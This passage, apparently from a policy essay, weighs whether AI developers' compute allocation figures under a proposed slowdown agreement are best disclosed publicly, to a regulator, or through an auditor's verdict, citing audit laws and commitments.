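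In this case the slowdown helps a developer outside the agreement more than the publication does. Chinese developers would notice within months that American models were improving more slowly, even without published figures. With the figures, they would learn about the change sooner and could be confident that it was deliberate rather than a technical setback. That could encourage them to invest more, or to join the slowdown if they also feared losing control of AI.

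### Who should see the figures

A company could show its compute allocation to everyone, only to a regulator, or only to an auditor who then announced whether it had kept to the agreed limit. These options differ mainly in what companies inside and outside the agreement would learn.

| Who sees the breakdown | What other signatories learn | What outsiders learn for free | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
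| Everyone | Each company's priorities, and whether it kept its promise | The same | Rivals can combine the shares with spending figures |
| A regulator | Only what officials announce | The same announcements, plus any leaks | Foreign rivals may not believe the regulator |
| An auditor, who publishes a verdict | Whether each company stayed within the limit | The same verdict | Readers have to trust the auditor |

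Lifland regards verification as essential and publication as merely desirable. Once an agreement exists, a verdict on whether each company is under the cap would be enough for most purposes. A rival deciding whether to go on pacing needs to know only that the others are under the cap, not whether they use 12% or 19%. A verdict also makes it harder to estimate a company's research compute from a known budget, although compliance with a 20% cap still reveals an upper limit.

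The argument for full publication is stronger before an agreement exists, when an auditor has no limit to certify. Larsen and Dean hope that a company that can prove it is holding back will put pressure on others to do the same, which they call a "race to the top". For that to happen, customers, employees and politicians would need figures that let them compare companies. Publication would also have let readers see that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, without waiting for anyone to decide whether that was acceptable.

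Reporting to a regulator protects companies' secrets best, and the European Union already collects compute totals from developers in confidence. A regulator could compare companies without showing them one another's figures, which might also make it legally easier for competitors to coordinate. But the public and foreign governments would have to trust the regulator. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American agency's assurance that American companies had slowed down, and American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese agency. *Plan A* avoids this problem by letting each side check for itself.

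Outside auditing of AI developers is growing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a new Illinois law, SB 315, which will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028. AVERI, an auditing organization led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill. In its framework for auditors, AVERI states that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These audits would cover compute allocation only if the law or the company's own commitments included it.

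The assessment at Anthropic lost its planned compute check partway through. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers could not weigh for themselves. Compute shares should be easier to audit than the causes of faster research, because an auditor can check a log of chip-hours against electricity use and supplier invoices. Deciding which projects count as capabilities work would be harder, and an auditor's verdict on that could hide as much disagreement as METR's did.

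A company could also release information in stages. Its auditor could announce within days whether it had stayed under the cap, and the company could publish the full breakdown six months later. Rivals would learn of a violation quickly, as an agreement requires, but would see the details only after the training run had ended. The public could then check the auditor's verdict against the figures, though too late to object to the run.
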